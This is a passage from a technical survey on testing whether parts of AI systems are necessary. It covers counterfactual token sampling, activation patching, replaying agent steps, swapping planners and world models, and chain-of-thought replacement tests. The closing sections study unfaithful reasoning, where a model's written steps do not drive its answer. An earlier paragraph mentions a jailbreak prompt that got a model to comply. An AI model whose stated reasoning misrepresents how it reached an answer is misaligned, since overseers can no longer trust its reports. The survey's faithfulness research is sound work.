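The third condition is hard to meet when a language model samples its words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible token, and a sampler draws one. A stand-in earlier in the pipeline changes the model's input text and therefore these probabilities. The tester then has to decide which token the sampler would have drawn from the new probabilities.

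*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that calls blue its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. The question is how the answer would have continued if the model had chosen purple. Sampling again might produce something unrelated, such as "Thanks for asking". Reusing the seed doesn't help, because the model now receives part of its answer as input and starts generating at a later position, so the random numbers no longer line up with the same tokens.

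Their solution gives each position i its own noise. The sampler adds a random number $U_{i,t}$ to the logarithm of each token's probability $D_{i,t}$ and picks the token with the highest total:

$$t_i = \arg\max_{t} \{\log D_{i,t} + U_{i,t}\}$$

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win exactly as often as its probability requires. To generate the alternative text, the tester does the following:

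1. During the original run, save the state of the random number generator at every position. This takes far less memory than saving a random number for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Make the change, such as replacing "blue" with "purple".
3. At each later position, let the model compute its new probabilities, regenerate the old noise, and pick the token with the highest total.

In the illustration, the answer goes on to call purple the colour of lavender. The method has counterfactual stability, which means the sampler switches to another token only if that token has become more likely relative to the original choice. For example, if the sampler chose token A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4, it will choose A again at 0.7 and 0.3, because A's total has risen and B's has fallen.

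Ravfogel and colleagues use the same sampler in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), mainly to study changes inside the model. They don't need a record of the noise because they infer which noise values could have produced the observed text and sample from those. Their method therefore works on existing text, but it gives a range of possible alternatives, whereas the saved noise gives exactly one.

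Neither method discovers what the sampler "would have done", because many samplers produce the same probabilities and different alternatives. Suppose the 80% and 75% are now the chances of success on one case, and the decision rests on a single yes-or-no token. The original run draws a number between 0 and 1 and succeeds if it is below 0.80. Here are three ways to connect the run with the stand-in to that draw:

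| Rule for the run with the stand-in | Range where only the original succeeds | Chance that the success needed the component |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same number, succeed below 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.80 | 6.25% |
| Draw a new number | – | 25% |
| Use the same number, succeed above 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 31.25% |

All three give the stand-in a success rate of exactly 75%, so no number of ordinary runs can show which is right. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that the alternative text is not identifiable without an assumption about the sampler, and choose Gumbel noise for its stability.

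With only two tokens, Gumbel noise gives the same result as the first row, so the component looks as dispensable as it can, given the success rates. The general reason, according to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), is that this method always raises the probability of the token the model originally produced. In the example, the stand-in's chance of success rises from 75% to 93.75% once the tester knows that the original succeeded.

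In practice, many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, and Chatzi and colleagues can't guarantee stability under that restriction. Also, because the noise is tied to positions, one extra word early in the new text gives every later word noise that originally applied to a different part of the sentence.

### Beckers's objection

Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that these methods rest on an ambiguous reading of what a language model is. There are two clear readings, and the methods follow neither:

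- **The literal reading.** A language model is a program on a deterministic machine, and a pseudo-random number generator produces its apparent randomness. The sampler is then part of the model, so nobody can replace it with a Gumbel sampler and still be studying the same model.
- **The intended reading.** A language model is a set of probabilities from which outputs come at random. Gumbel methods turn this into a deterministic system with hidden noise, which is not how its designers mean it to work.

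Beckers prefers the intended reading, on which the original output carries no information about what the model would have written after a different prompt. The tester can therefore run the model again on the new prompt. If the prompt hasn't changed, the tester keeps the original output. This works with any commercial model because it doesn't require access to the sampler. Beckers agrees that for a deterministic model, running it on the new prompt gives the right answer.

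On Beckers's account, then, the answer in the example is 25%, four times the Gumbel answer. He treats stability as an optional preference for alternatives close to the original. That preference helps when comparing several models with fewer samples, but it makes it harder to explain an output by finding a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different result.

A test of necessity also looks for different results, so Gumbel noise is a poor default for it. But rerunning the model involves a choice too, because it assumes that the randomness in the two runs is independent. An office that has to say whether one sampled decision needed a component can report 25% as the result under independent sampling, and 6.25% to 31.25% as the range across all the ways the two runs could share randomness. The choice hardly matters when the model's probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

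### Activation patching and claims about one prompt

Interpretability researchers usually report the effect of activation patching as an average over many prompts, such as the average fall in the probability of the correct word. Joshi and colleagues argue that such an average supports a claim about the patch's average effect on those prompts. Necessity, as they define it, concerns one particular prompt and needs counterfactual evidence.

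They explain the difference with a model that refuses harmful requests. If overwriting the model's internal states changes how often it refuses, a researcher can say that the edit affects refusal under the tested conditions. A counterfactual claim is about one jailbreak prompt that the model complied with, and states what change to its internal state would have made it refuse. Even if correct, the claim applies only to that run, unless the researcher also has an account of how the model's parts work together.

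By this standard, calling a circuit a key mediator of a behaviour is a counterfactual claim, but the usual evidence for it shows only the effect of an intervention. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

When a network runs without sampling, its output is a fixed function of its input, so a researcher can test necessity for a single decision directly by patching the network on one prompt and comparing the two outputs. Researchers who average over many prompts already have the result for each one and only have to report it. If a patch turns 20 of 100 right answers into wrong ones, those 20 answers depended on having the original value rather than the patched one.

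The argument that a component is necessary for a decision is much stronger when researchers test more than one replacement. An answer may fail because the replacement value was misleading, and a better value would have avoided the failure. The result of one patch also doesn't show what any other edit would have done on the same prompt.

Editing part of a model can change an answer even if the original answer didn't need that part. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They estimated which directions in a model's internal states represent concepts such as "bicycle", then altered the states along those directions. The edits could redirect the models' answers on questions that take several steps of reasoning, and the effects generally grew with the number of directions used for each concept. This is good evidence that the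 concepts take part in the reasoning. To learn how many of the original answers needed a concept, a tester would have to replace it with a neutral value on each example and count the answers that fail.

### Replaying the steps of an agent

An agent makes many decisions in one run, and the tester may want to know which ones were necessary for the result. *TrajEvolve* (2026), a method for training agents, deletes one step from a successful run and replays the remaining actions as recorded. If the task can no longer succeed, the step counts as necessary. Otherwise, it counts as redundant.

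In one example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the agent had to take a knife, clean it and put it in its place. It could do none of these without the step of going to the countertop, while only the cleaning failed without the step of going to the sink. Two earlier visits to other places and the steps of opening what was there were redundant.

This tests whether a step is necessary when the rest of the recorded actions stay fixed. A step that passes the test may still not have been necessary for the agent, which could have skipped the countertop and gone there on its next turn. The test can also mark a useful step as unnecessary. The two early visits may have told the agent where the knife was not, but the replay can't measure the value of that information because the fixed list of actions already goes to the right place. The method also can't label steps in failed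 runs, so its developers train a separate classifier for those.

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, lets the agent continue freely after the change. In 50 ALFWorld runs by an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang replaced the action at each step with each of four alternatives the agent might have chosen. The agent then played every version, including the original, to the end at least three times. The effect of a step is the success rate with the original action minus the average success rate with the alternatives.

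At 13.1% of the Qwen agent's steps, 300 draws didn't produce four usable alternatives, so the effect was undefined. At most of these steps, the agent was nearly certain what to do. For a similar agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was undefined at 26.8% of the steps. A tester could insert an action that the agent would never choose, but that would test something different.

Of the 1,768 remaining steps in the Qwen runs, 30.5% had a nonzero measured effect. Most of these could be chance, since the 95% interval excluded zero at only 24 steps. Zhang then chose 172 steps and played each version 16 times, or 80 replays per step. Only 3 effects were distinguishable from zero. A second, independent set of replays ranked the steps quite differently, with a correlation of 0.33. The other 169 steps may still have mattered. Half of the intervals were at least 59 points wide, so a step that changed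 the chance of success by 20 points would usually have gone unnoticed.

Each effect is also an average over random continuations. If the original action succeeded in 12 of 16 replays and an alternative succeeded in 8 of 16, the probability that a success needed the original action could be anywhere from 33% to 67%, even without sampling error.

Replaying every step is too expensive for most training, so developers use credit signals, cheaper scores that are supposed to show how much each step contributed. Zhang tested three:

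- **Judge:** a larger language model rates each step.
- **Implicit credit:** a score based on how much the probability of the agent's action changes once the model knows how the run ended.
- **Confidence:** the probability that the agent gave its own action.

Within each run, Zhang compared the rankings of steps by the judge and by implicit credit with their ranking by replay. The median correlation was 0.11 for the judge, which is weak but better than shuffled scores would give (p = 0.002). For implicit credit it was 0.02, indistinguishable from chance. In a second comparison, neither signal did detectably better than a single stored shuffle. Implicit credit mostly followed the agent's confidence, with a median correlation of 0.75. In one run, the agent repeated a useless attempt to pick up a cloth, and its confidence in the repetitions exceeded 99.99%.

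A more practical test used 30 failed runs. Each signal picked the step with the lowest score. Zhang used one set of replays to find the best alternative action at that step and a fresh set to measure its success rate. Choosing a step at random served as the comparison. The table gives the results in percentage points:

| How Zhang chose the step | Gain over the original action | Advantage over a random step (adjusted interval) |
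|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.1 | – |
| Judge | 5.0 | 3.5 (0.0 to 9.0) |
| Implicit credit | 8.5 | 3.3 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| Confidence | 8.5 | 3.3 (−2.1 to 13.3) |

The last column compares final success rates. It isn't the difference between the gains, because the original actions did better at some steps than at others. Implicit credit and confidence picked the same step in 23 of the 30 runs, so their matching results aren't independent evidence.

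None of the three signals was clearly better than choosing a step at random. But with only 30 runs, the intervals don't rule out an advantage of 9 to 13 points, so the signals may still be useful.

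## Replacing planners, world models and language models in agents

Replacing one action in an agent's run shows only whether that action mattered. To test whether the agent needs the component that chose it, researchers replace whole components, such as the search that plans ahead, the model that predicts what an action will do, or the language model that picks the next step. These components usually have several jobs each, so the result depends on which of those jobs the replacement does.

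### Planning in MuZero

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, plans with a learned model of its environment. Its policy suggests promising moves, its value function estimates how well things will go from a position, and its dynamics model predicts what each move leads to. Monte Carlo tree search uses all three to try out many sequences of moves in the learned model, and favours the first moves that led to the best results.

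MuZero uses search to produce the targets that its policy learns from, to pick moves during training, and to pick moves at test time. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) replaced the search in different combinations of these three uses. In its place, they used a one-step lookahead to produce the learning targets and the policy alone to pick moves. They kept the rest of the system the same and trained on eight tasks, including Atari games, the puzzle game Sokoban, Go on a small board and simulated robots. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is that of the full MuZero.

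| Learning targets | Moves in training | Moves at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Policy | Policy | 46.7% |
| Search | Policy | Policy | 68.5% |
| One step | Search | Policy | 66.7% |
| Search | Search | Policy | 90.3% |
| Search | Search | Search | 100% |

The first four rows cover training with search used to produce targets, to choose training moves, for both, and for neither. Search adds 21.8 points when used only for targets, 20.0 points when used only for choosing moves, and 43.6 points when used for both. The two gains roughly add up, so neither use of search substitutes for the other.

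The last two rows differ only at test time. Removing the search from a trained agent lowers its score by about 10 points at the median, but by much more in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum. If a drop of 10 points is acceptable, test-time search is necessary for those two tasks but not for the typical one. In two other games, Hero and Minipacman, the best version used search only to choose moves during training, so the full MuZero would have done better with less planning.

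Hamrick and colleagues also simplified the search. Looking only two steps ahead still gave reasonable results in Sokoban and Go, which seem to demand the most planning. Balancing new moves against proven ones deep inside the search tree made a difference only in Go. The number of simulated sequences affected performance in every task, and too many reduced it in several.

Performance collapsed when Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn, instead of tree search. This happened even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned dynamics model. In Sokoban, an agent with five simulations could try each possible move once and take the one with the highest value, yet it did far worse than with no search at all. The researchers suggest that the value function was unreliable for moves the policy rarely makes, which tree search mostly avoids.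 An agent trained with breadth-first search from the start might have learned better values, so the result doesn't show that the task requires tree search.

With the usual tree search, the perfect simulator raised scores by a median of only about 2 points. A better world model would therefore have helped little at test time on most of these tasks. (Ms. Pacman was an exception, but there the simulator also gave away hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.)

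These results don't show how planning compares with using no model at all, because even the simplest version uses the learned model for one step. The scores also come from agents that had a large, fixed amount of training, and planning may matter more when experience is scarce.

### Adding requirements to a coding agent

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) presents an agent that writes a program simulating the game, checks it against all observations so far, simplifies it, and plans with it before acting. The agent showed promise, but the results didn't establish which of these parts it needed.

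He therefore compared four versions of a simpler agent. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, describes them as a ladder on which each version keeps the requirements of the one before:

1. **Textual.** The agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
2. **Executable.** It also maintains a program that simulates the game, and another that plans with it.
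3. **Simplification.** It also receives regular prompts to replace special cases in the program with general rules.
4. **Verification.** It also has to make the program reproduce every recorded screen exactly, using a fixed format and ready-made checking programs.

All four used the same coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, with the same game software and action limits. Each version played each of the 25 public games once in each of four settings. These are the average scores out of 100:

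| Model and reasoning effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a simulator lowered the score in three of the four settings. Simplification raised it in every setting except the weakest, where the agent may not yet have had a stable model to simplify. The version with verification scored highest in all four settings. If the four versions were equally good, a version named in advance would have a 1 in 256 chance of doing this, so the result is good evidence that the verification package helps.

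The size of the benefit is much less certain. In one game, the verification version with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort scored 4.8, while the textual version scored 90.6. If the verification version had matched that score, its 25-game average would have been 3.4 points higher, and its lead over the textual version would have been 5.7 points instead of 2.3. One attempt per game is too few to tell how often such failures happen.

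Verification also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the textual version, weighted by price. With GPT-5.5, more reasoning was a better use of tokens than more checking. Raising the textual version's effort from high to extra high increased its score by 13.7 points and its token use by only 8%. It then scored 6.9 points higher than the verification version at high effort, with a third of the tokens.

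### What a nested design can't show

A nested design like Rodionov's adds components in a fixed order. Call the simulator A, simplification B and verification C. His four versions measure V(∅), V(A), V(AB) and V(ABC), where V(∅) is the score of the textual agent. Whether the full agent needs simplification depends on

$$V(ABC) - V(AC)$$

and no version on the ladder measures V(AC). The step from A to AB shows what simplification adds when there is no verification. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, that step is worth 7.2 points. But if an agent with verification and no simplification scored 65, the full agent's 65.6 would mean that simplification was unnecessary at a tolerance of one point. If it scored 52, simplification would be essential. The published scores are compatible with both.

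The ladder tests necessity from the top down. Comparing the last two versions shows what the full agent loses without verification, and comparing the first and last shows what it loses without any of the three requirements. Rodionov names verification without simplification as a missing comparison. He also points out that the last step adds a fixed program format and templates as well as the checks. Codex has to run the checks itself, and the controller doesn't enforce this, so comparing the last two versions measures the effect of instructing and equipping the agent to verify, rather than the effect of verification itself.

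The textual agent didn't have to maintain a lasting simulator, but it could still write and run short scripts when useful, or invent its own checks. This is the right comparison for a developer deciding what to require of a coding agent, but it doesn't show that the agent could manage without code.

In a follow-up with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum effort, the textual agent completed all 183 public levels in 10,111 actions, compared with 17,135 for people. The verification agent took 7,758 actions but used 3.4 times as many tokens as the textual agent. At maximum effort, none of the three requirements is necessary for this model to complete the levels. But the textual agent's official score was 96.0, compared with 98.8 for the verification agent, a larger loss than a one-point tolerance allows. At extra high effort, the textual agent left five levels unsolved.

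The games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so its training data may have included material about them. An agent with prior knowledge of a game has less need for a simulator of it, so all three requirements could look less necessary than they would be on new games.

### World models inside a policy

An agent can learn a great deal about its environment without a separate world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can recover this model from the agent's policy alone.

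The proof works by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We ask the agent to press it 100 times and to aim for either at most k openings or more than k. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, which is more than k openings when k is small and at most k when k is large. If it switches at about k = 70, we can infer that the button works about 70% of the time. Repeating this for every situation and action gives a full table of probabilities. The estimates become more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often.

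The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment and that the environment's rules don't change. It doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. It also doesn't establish how the agent represents its knowledge or whether it simulates anything before it acts. The table of probabilities is implicit in the agent's choices and need not be stored in readable form anywhere in the agent.

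A replacement test can show that an agent doesn't need an explicit world-model module, even though the theorem shows that every general agent must have the corresponding knowledge. When Rodionov removed the required simulator, the language model could still form expectations about the game from its conversation and its written description. The experiment therefore tested whether those expectations had to be maintained as a program.

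The theorem doesn't apply to a MuZero agent trained to win at Go, because that agent has only one goal. But its policy learned from the results of thousands of searches, and it retains what it learned when search is removed at test time, much as a distilled classifier retains what it learned from a language model. When search was used in neither of its two training roles, the policy had no search results to learn from, and the median score was 46.7% instead of 90.3%.

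To test whether an agent relies on knowledge in its policy, a tester has to make that knowledge wrong or unavailable. One way is to change a rule of the environment and see whether an explicit module, which the agent can correct, now helps more. Hamrick and colleagues ran a related test on Minipacman agents in unfamiliar mazes. Searching with a perfect simulator helped agents that had trained on only a few mazes, but they still did much worse than agents trained directly on the test mazes. The correct world model did not make up for a policy and value function that had not learned to handle the new mazes.

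### Deciding when to offer help

A proactive assistant watches what someone does on a computer and offers help without being asked. It must decide when to step in and what to help with, and developers usually leave both decisions to a language model. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both decisions to a small graph model instead. The graph model links each event in a session to the files, applications and searches involved. For every event, it estimates the probability that help is wanted and scores how relevant each linked item is. If the probability is at least 0.5, a language model uses the recent history and the scored items to write a suggestion.

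The researchers tested this with 14 language models, using the same graph model and threshold for all of them. A separate trained model judged the suggestions. They then replaced parts of the pipeline:

| Version | What changed | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | – | 74.0 |
| Help at every event | The timing decision is always "yes" | 70.7 |
| Random items | The list contains unrelated items | 65.4 |
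| Language model decides | No graph model, and a different prompt | 61.3 |

With all 14 language models, the full pipeline scored higher than the version in which the language model decides when to act. The margin was 2.8 points for GPT-5.4 and 26.1 for the much smaller Qwen2-7B. On this benchmark, the assistant doesn't need a language model to make that decision.

Good timing explains only a small part of the gain. Replacing the timing decision with a constant, so that help is offered at every event, lowered the score by 3.2 points on average. This version still beat the one in which the language model makes the decision, again for all 14 models. The graph model is already close to constant, since it answers "yes" to 59% of events without linked items and 92% of the rest, or about 81% overall. Most of the advantage must come from the list of items and its accompanying prompt. The version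 in which the language model decides lacks both, as well as three worked examples.

Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of timing on the saved suggestions of two language models that other researchers had fine-tuned for this task. They deleted the suggestions at events where the graph model would not have triggered one, and changed nothing else. F1 rose by 1.4 and 0.9 points, while calls to the language model fell by 25% and 21%, so the main benefit of better timing was fewer calls.

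The random-items control kept the timing but replaced the items with random ones from the training data. Its loss of 8.6 points probably overstates the value of choosing items well. Under the prompt, the language model has to build its suggestion around the first item, so a random one steers it towards an unrelated file. Li and Janson describe this spoofing problem inside neural networks. An empty list would be a fairer replacement, since the prompt already includes instructions for that case. Timing still needs a control that selects 81% of events at random, which would show whether the choice of moments matters or only their number.

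Liu and colleagues also compared how well nine triggers, the components that decide the timing, identify events where help is required. The graph model had an AUC of 0.738. The best language-model trigger, a fine-tuned Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, had 0.668, and a table of how often each kind of action had required help had 0.585. The graph model took 11 milliseconds per event on a server, and the Qwen3 model took 40. None of the language models had more than 8 billion parameters, and the graph model had extra training data from the labels for relevant items, so a large language model trained for the purpose might still be a better trigger.

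### A rule in place of a language-model planner

Zhao, Liu and Wang (2026) found the opposite in *SenseAgent*, where a language model did better than a rule. SenseAgent recognises activities such as walking or lying down from motion sensors. Recognition gets worse when a sensor sits on an unfamiliar part of the body, and several corrections can help in some cases and harm in others. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads a report on the incoming data and proposes one of three methods. The raw method uses the original classifier, the gravity method corrects for the sensor's orientation, and the groupwise method treats still and moving periods separately. A verifier with fixed thresholds can then reject a proposal to use the gravity method.

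Zhao and colleagues replaced the language model with a fixed set of rules and kept the reports, methods, memory and verifier. They also calculated the results of an oracle that uses the correct labels to pick the best method for each new setting. The table shows the gain over the raw method in F1, averaged over activities and expressed in points:

| Dataset | Rules | Language model | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
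| Feng | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| HHAR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| PAMAP2 | 2.9 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| TNDA | 0.5 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| All settings | 0.3 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

Overall, the language model achieved 64% of the oracle's gain and the rules achieved 8%. With a tolerance of one point, the rules can't replace the language model on PAMAP2 or TNDA, but they can on the other two datasets. On Feng, they do slightly better than the language model. The overall percentages weight every setting equally, and TNDA alone accounts for about 94% of the language model's total gain.

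Other results from the same study suggest that the rules were a weak substitute for the language model. Always using the gravity method gave an F1 of 0.425 on PAMAP2 and 0.598 on TNDA, the two datasets where the language model had seemed necessary. The full agent scored slightly lower, at 0.413 and 0.593. Always using gravity does badly elsewhere, with 0.576 on Feng compared with the full agent's 0.772, and an operator wouldn't know in advance whether it would suit their setting.

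The verifier already helps with that problem. On Feng, it rejected a gravity proposal in 93.7% of runs and accepted one in another 1.6%, so the language model must have proposed the gravity method about 95% of the time. The figure is also about 95% on TNDA, 79% on PAMAP2 and 71% on HHAR. Without the verifier, the agent's score on Feng fell to 0.576, the same as always using the gravity method. On these datasets, the language model often behaves much like a constant, and the verifier determines when its proposal is rejected.

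The most informative test would therefore replace the language model with a rule that always proposes the gravity method, and keep the verifier. If this version scored within a point of the full agent, the language model would be unnecessary for choosing the method. The language model also decides how to update the agent's memory of recent data, so a tester would have to hold those choices constant too or replace them separately.

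Replacing the Qwen3.5-9B planner with GPT-5.4 raised F1 by only 0.3 points on TNDA and did not change it on HHAR, although the verifier overruled GPT-5.4 much less often. On HHAR, the oracle's gain of 6.5 points shows that better choices were possible. But the verifier rejected every gravity proposal there, even though the gravity method would have done at least as well as the raw one in 38% of runs. The verifier may therefore prevent any planner from achieving some of the oracle's gain, just as BARBICAN's release rules limited the gain from better classifiers.

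### Choosing measures in an epidemic

A simple rule did better in EpiWorld, a system that recommends public-health measures for US states. A language model proposes the measures, using official protocols and estimates of the disease's spread, and a learned world model predicts what happens next. In *EpiWorld*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how much lower simulated hospitalisations were over eight weeks than under the historical measures.

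Memon and colleagues replaced the language model with a rule that responds in proportion to the severity of the outbreak and chooses from the same library of options. With the overall intensity of the measures matched, the rule achieved 59% of the language model's reduction. Without this matching, the language model might have done better just by recommending stricter measures. They conclude that the difference came from timing and targeting. That is plausible, since the available options and overall intensity were the same, but they tested only one rule, and a better one might close part of the gap.

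EpidRLearn, a reinforcement-learning method without a language model, came closer to the language model's performance than the severity rule did. On data from the Omicron wave, it reduced hospitalisations by 37.5%, about 82% of the 46.0% reduction achieved by the language model in its basic form. This comparison doesn't equalise the intensity of the measures. If learned policies are allowed as replacements alongside rules, the loss from removing the language model is smaller than the severity rule suggests, but it would still exceed any modest tolerance.

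In simulated COVID-19 epidemics, the system didn't need a large language model to keep hospitalisations low. Qwen2.5-7B in the basic form led to 0.088 hospitalisations per 100,000 people and GPT-5 to 0.141, although the smaller Qwen model may have recommended stricter measures.

It is safer not to count Memon and colleagues' results on three datasets, one real and two simulated, as three independent confirmations, because the six methods' reductions are almost exactly proportional from one dataset to the next. Each method's reduction on the Omicron data is about 2.7 times its reduction on simulated COVID-19, and its reduction on simulated influenza is about 1.5 times its reduction on simulated COVID-19. Results from separate tests would normally vary more. Rerunning all the policies in the separate simulator that had generated the COVID-19 data was a better check. The ranking stayed the same,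 with reductions of 18.3% for the basic language model and 14.7% for EpidRLearn, so the language model wasn't simply exploiting errors in the learned world model.

A component that adds little by itself can still be necessary if a later one depends on it, as in EpiWorld. Giving the basic language model a fixed set of skills, such as methods for estimating the speed of transmission, improved the reduction by only 0.7 to 2.0 points. Then letting it learn lessons from simulated epidemics added another 4 to 11 points. The lessons work by adjusting the skills' settings, so without the skills they would have nothing to adjust.

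### Agents with several language-model roles

Some agents use language models in several roles, and a tester may want to know which roles need a strong model. *NetAgent* (Fu, Song and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that analyses network traffic using language models in three roles. A decision maker sets the next question and judges the findings, a planner turns the question into a sequence of steps, and an executor writes and runs the code.

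Fu and colleagues compared NetAgent with 28 other methods on nine tasks. One was a ReAct agent, a simpler design that alternates between reasoning and acting, equipped with NetAgent's library of more than 150 tools. NetAgent did better on all nine tasks, so the tools alone don't account for its results. But switching to the ReAct agent replaces NetAgent's division into roles, database of attack patterns, memory and way of running code all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of these parts matter.

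To separate the roles, a tester can put a weaker model into one role at a time and keep the strong model in the other two. If the agent still performs as well, that role doesn't need the strong model, though it may still need a language model. The other roles can also hide a loss in performance. If a weak planner produces a bad plan, the decision maker can detect the poor findings and ask again, and the executor can use error messages to repair faulty code. The final accuracy may then stay the same while the agent takes twice as many rounds, so the tester should count rounds and tokens as well as right answers. Even if the agent performs as well with each role weakened separately, the tester still has to weaken all three together.

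## Replacing written reasoning

Even when an agent has only one language model, a tester can often replace the reasoning the model writes before it answers, called a chain of thought. The model uses this text as input when it produces the answer, so a tester can swap in different text and compare the answers without access to the model's internals.

Corrupting the written reasoning and leaving it out can suggest opposite conclusions about whether the model needs it. The accuracies below are invented examples for one model on two tasks. The filler is a row of dots as long as the original text, and the corrupted text argues for a wrong answer.

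| Text before the answer (invented figures) | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 95% | 80% |
| None | 95% | 45% |
| Filler | 94% | 52% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 38% | 22% |

Corrupted reasoning lowers accuracy by 57 points on the easy task and 58 on the hard one, so the text affects the model's answers in both. Despite the similar drops, only the hard task depends on good reasoning. The model does the easy task just as well with no text, so the misleading content causes the entire 57-point drop. On the hard task, 35 points come from losing the good reasoning and another 23 from reading bad reasoning.

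The filler recovers 7 of those 35 points, perhaps because the model can compute with the extra tokens. The other 28 depend on what the text contains, unless a different filler would do better. With a tolerance of two points, neither an empty text nor dots can replace the written reasoning on the hard task. The whole original may not be necessary, however, since a summary a tenth as long might also reach 80%.

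### What each replacement isolates

| Replacement | What it removes | What an unchanged answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| No text | The content and the extra computation | The model can answer directly |
| Truncated text | Everything after the cut | The answer didn't need the rest |
| Filler of equal length | The content | Extra computation is enough, if any was needed |
| Paraphrase | The exact wording | The meaning is enough |
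| Text with an inserted error | The correctness of one step | The model ignored the error or corrected it |
| Another input's reasoning | The link between the text and this question | The model answered from the question |

The tester must also decide whether to let the model keep writing after the edit. If the model has to answer immediately, the result shows how much its answer depends on the edited text. If it can continue, it may rewrite a missing step or detect an error.

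The last replacement can separate two models that look identical in normal use. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) considers a model that reads a problem $e_1$, writes an intermediate step $e_2$ and then gives an answer $\hat f_2(e_1, e_2)$. In perfect step-by-step reasoning, the answer depends only on $e_2$. In perfect skip-step reasoning, the model ignores what it wrote:

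$$\hat f_2(e_1, e_2) = f(e_1) \quad \text{for all } e_1, e_2$$

When the written step fits the problem, a model that follows the step and a model that works from the problem itself can give the same answer. Replacing the step with one from a different problem shows which of the two the model is doing.

### Early results on eight tasks

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried most of these replacements on a 175-billion-parameter model. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences each. In one test, they cut the text after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over the positions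 of the cut or the mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 11% | 20% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
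| ARC Challenge (science) | 88% | 90% | 5% | 11% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

LogiQA has the second-highest rates of changed answers, yet the written reasoning adds only one point of accuracy. If a loss of two points is acceptable, the reasoning is unnecessary for accuracy on LogiQA, but it is still needed to preserve individual answers. The model did better on HellaSwag without any written reasoning.

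Replacing the text with dots didn't raise accuracy above that of a direct answer on any task, and slightly lowered it on some. Paraphrasing the text made almost no difference. For that test, a language model that wasn't given the question reworded the beginning of the text, and the original model wrote the rest. Lanham and colleagues didn't paraphrase the ending because it usually states the answer, which any good paraphrase would repeat.

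How much a model depends on its written reasoning also varies with its size. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than one with 175 billion did. On addition problems, the answer was more likely to stay the same without the written reasoning when the model was larger or the sums were easier.

### When dots can replace reasoning

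A transformer computes internal states for every token it reads, including dots, and later tokens can use those states. Dots therefore let it do more computation in parallel. But every dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so the model can't use dots to record a result and start a new calculation from it. Dots should help only with problems that split into parts the model can compute in parallel.

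In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) built such a problem. They trained small models, with 34 million parameters, from scratch to read a list of short digit strings and decide whether any three add up to zero in every position, ignoring carries. On lists of 12 strings with three digits each, the model reached 100% accuracy with filler dots. Without them it reached 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. On a second task, matching pairs in a disguised list, accuracy was 95.1% with written steps, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither.

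This depended on how the model was trained. Half of the training examples contained dots, and the other half contained written steps that didn't depend on one another, such as the sum of every pair. Models trained only on examples with dots stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. When each written step depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning, eight of nine training runs produced a model that couldn't use the dots. The model therefore needed written steps during training but could do the task without them afterwards.

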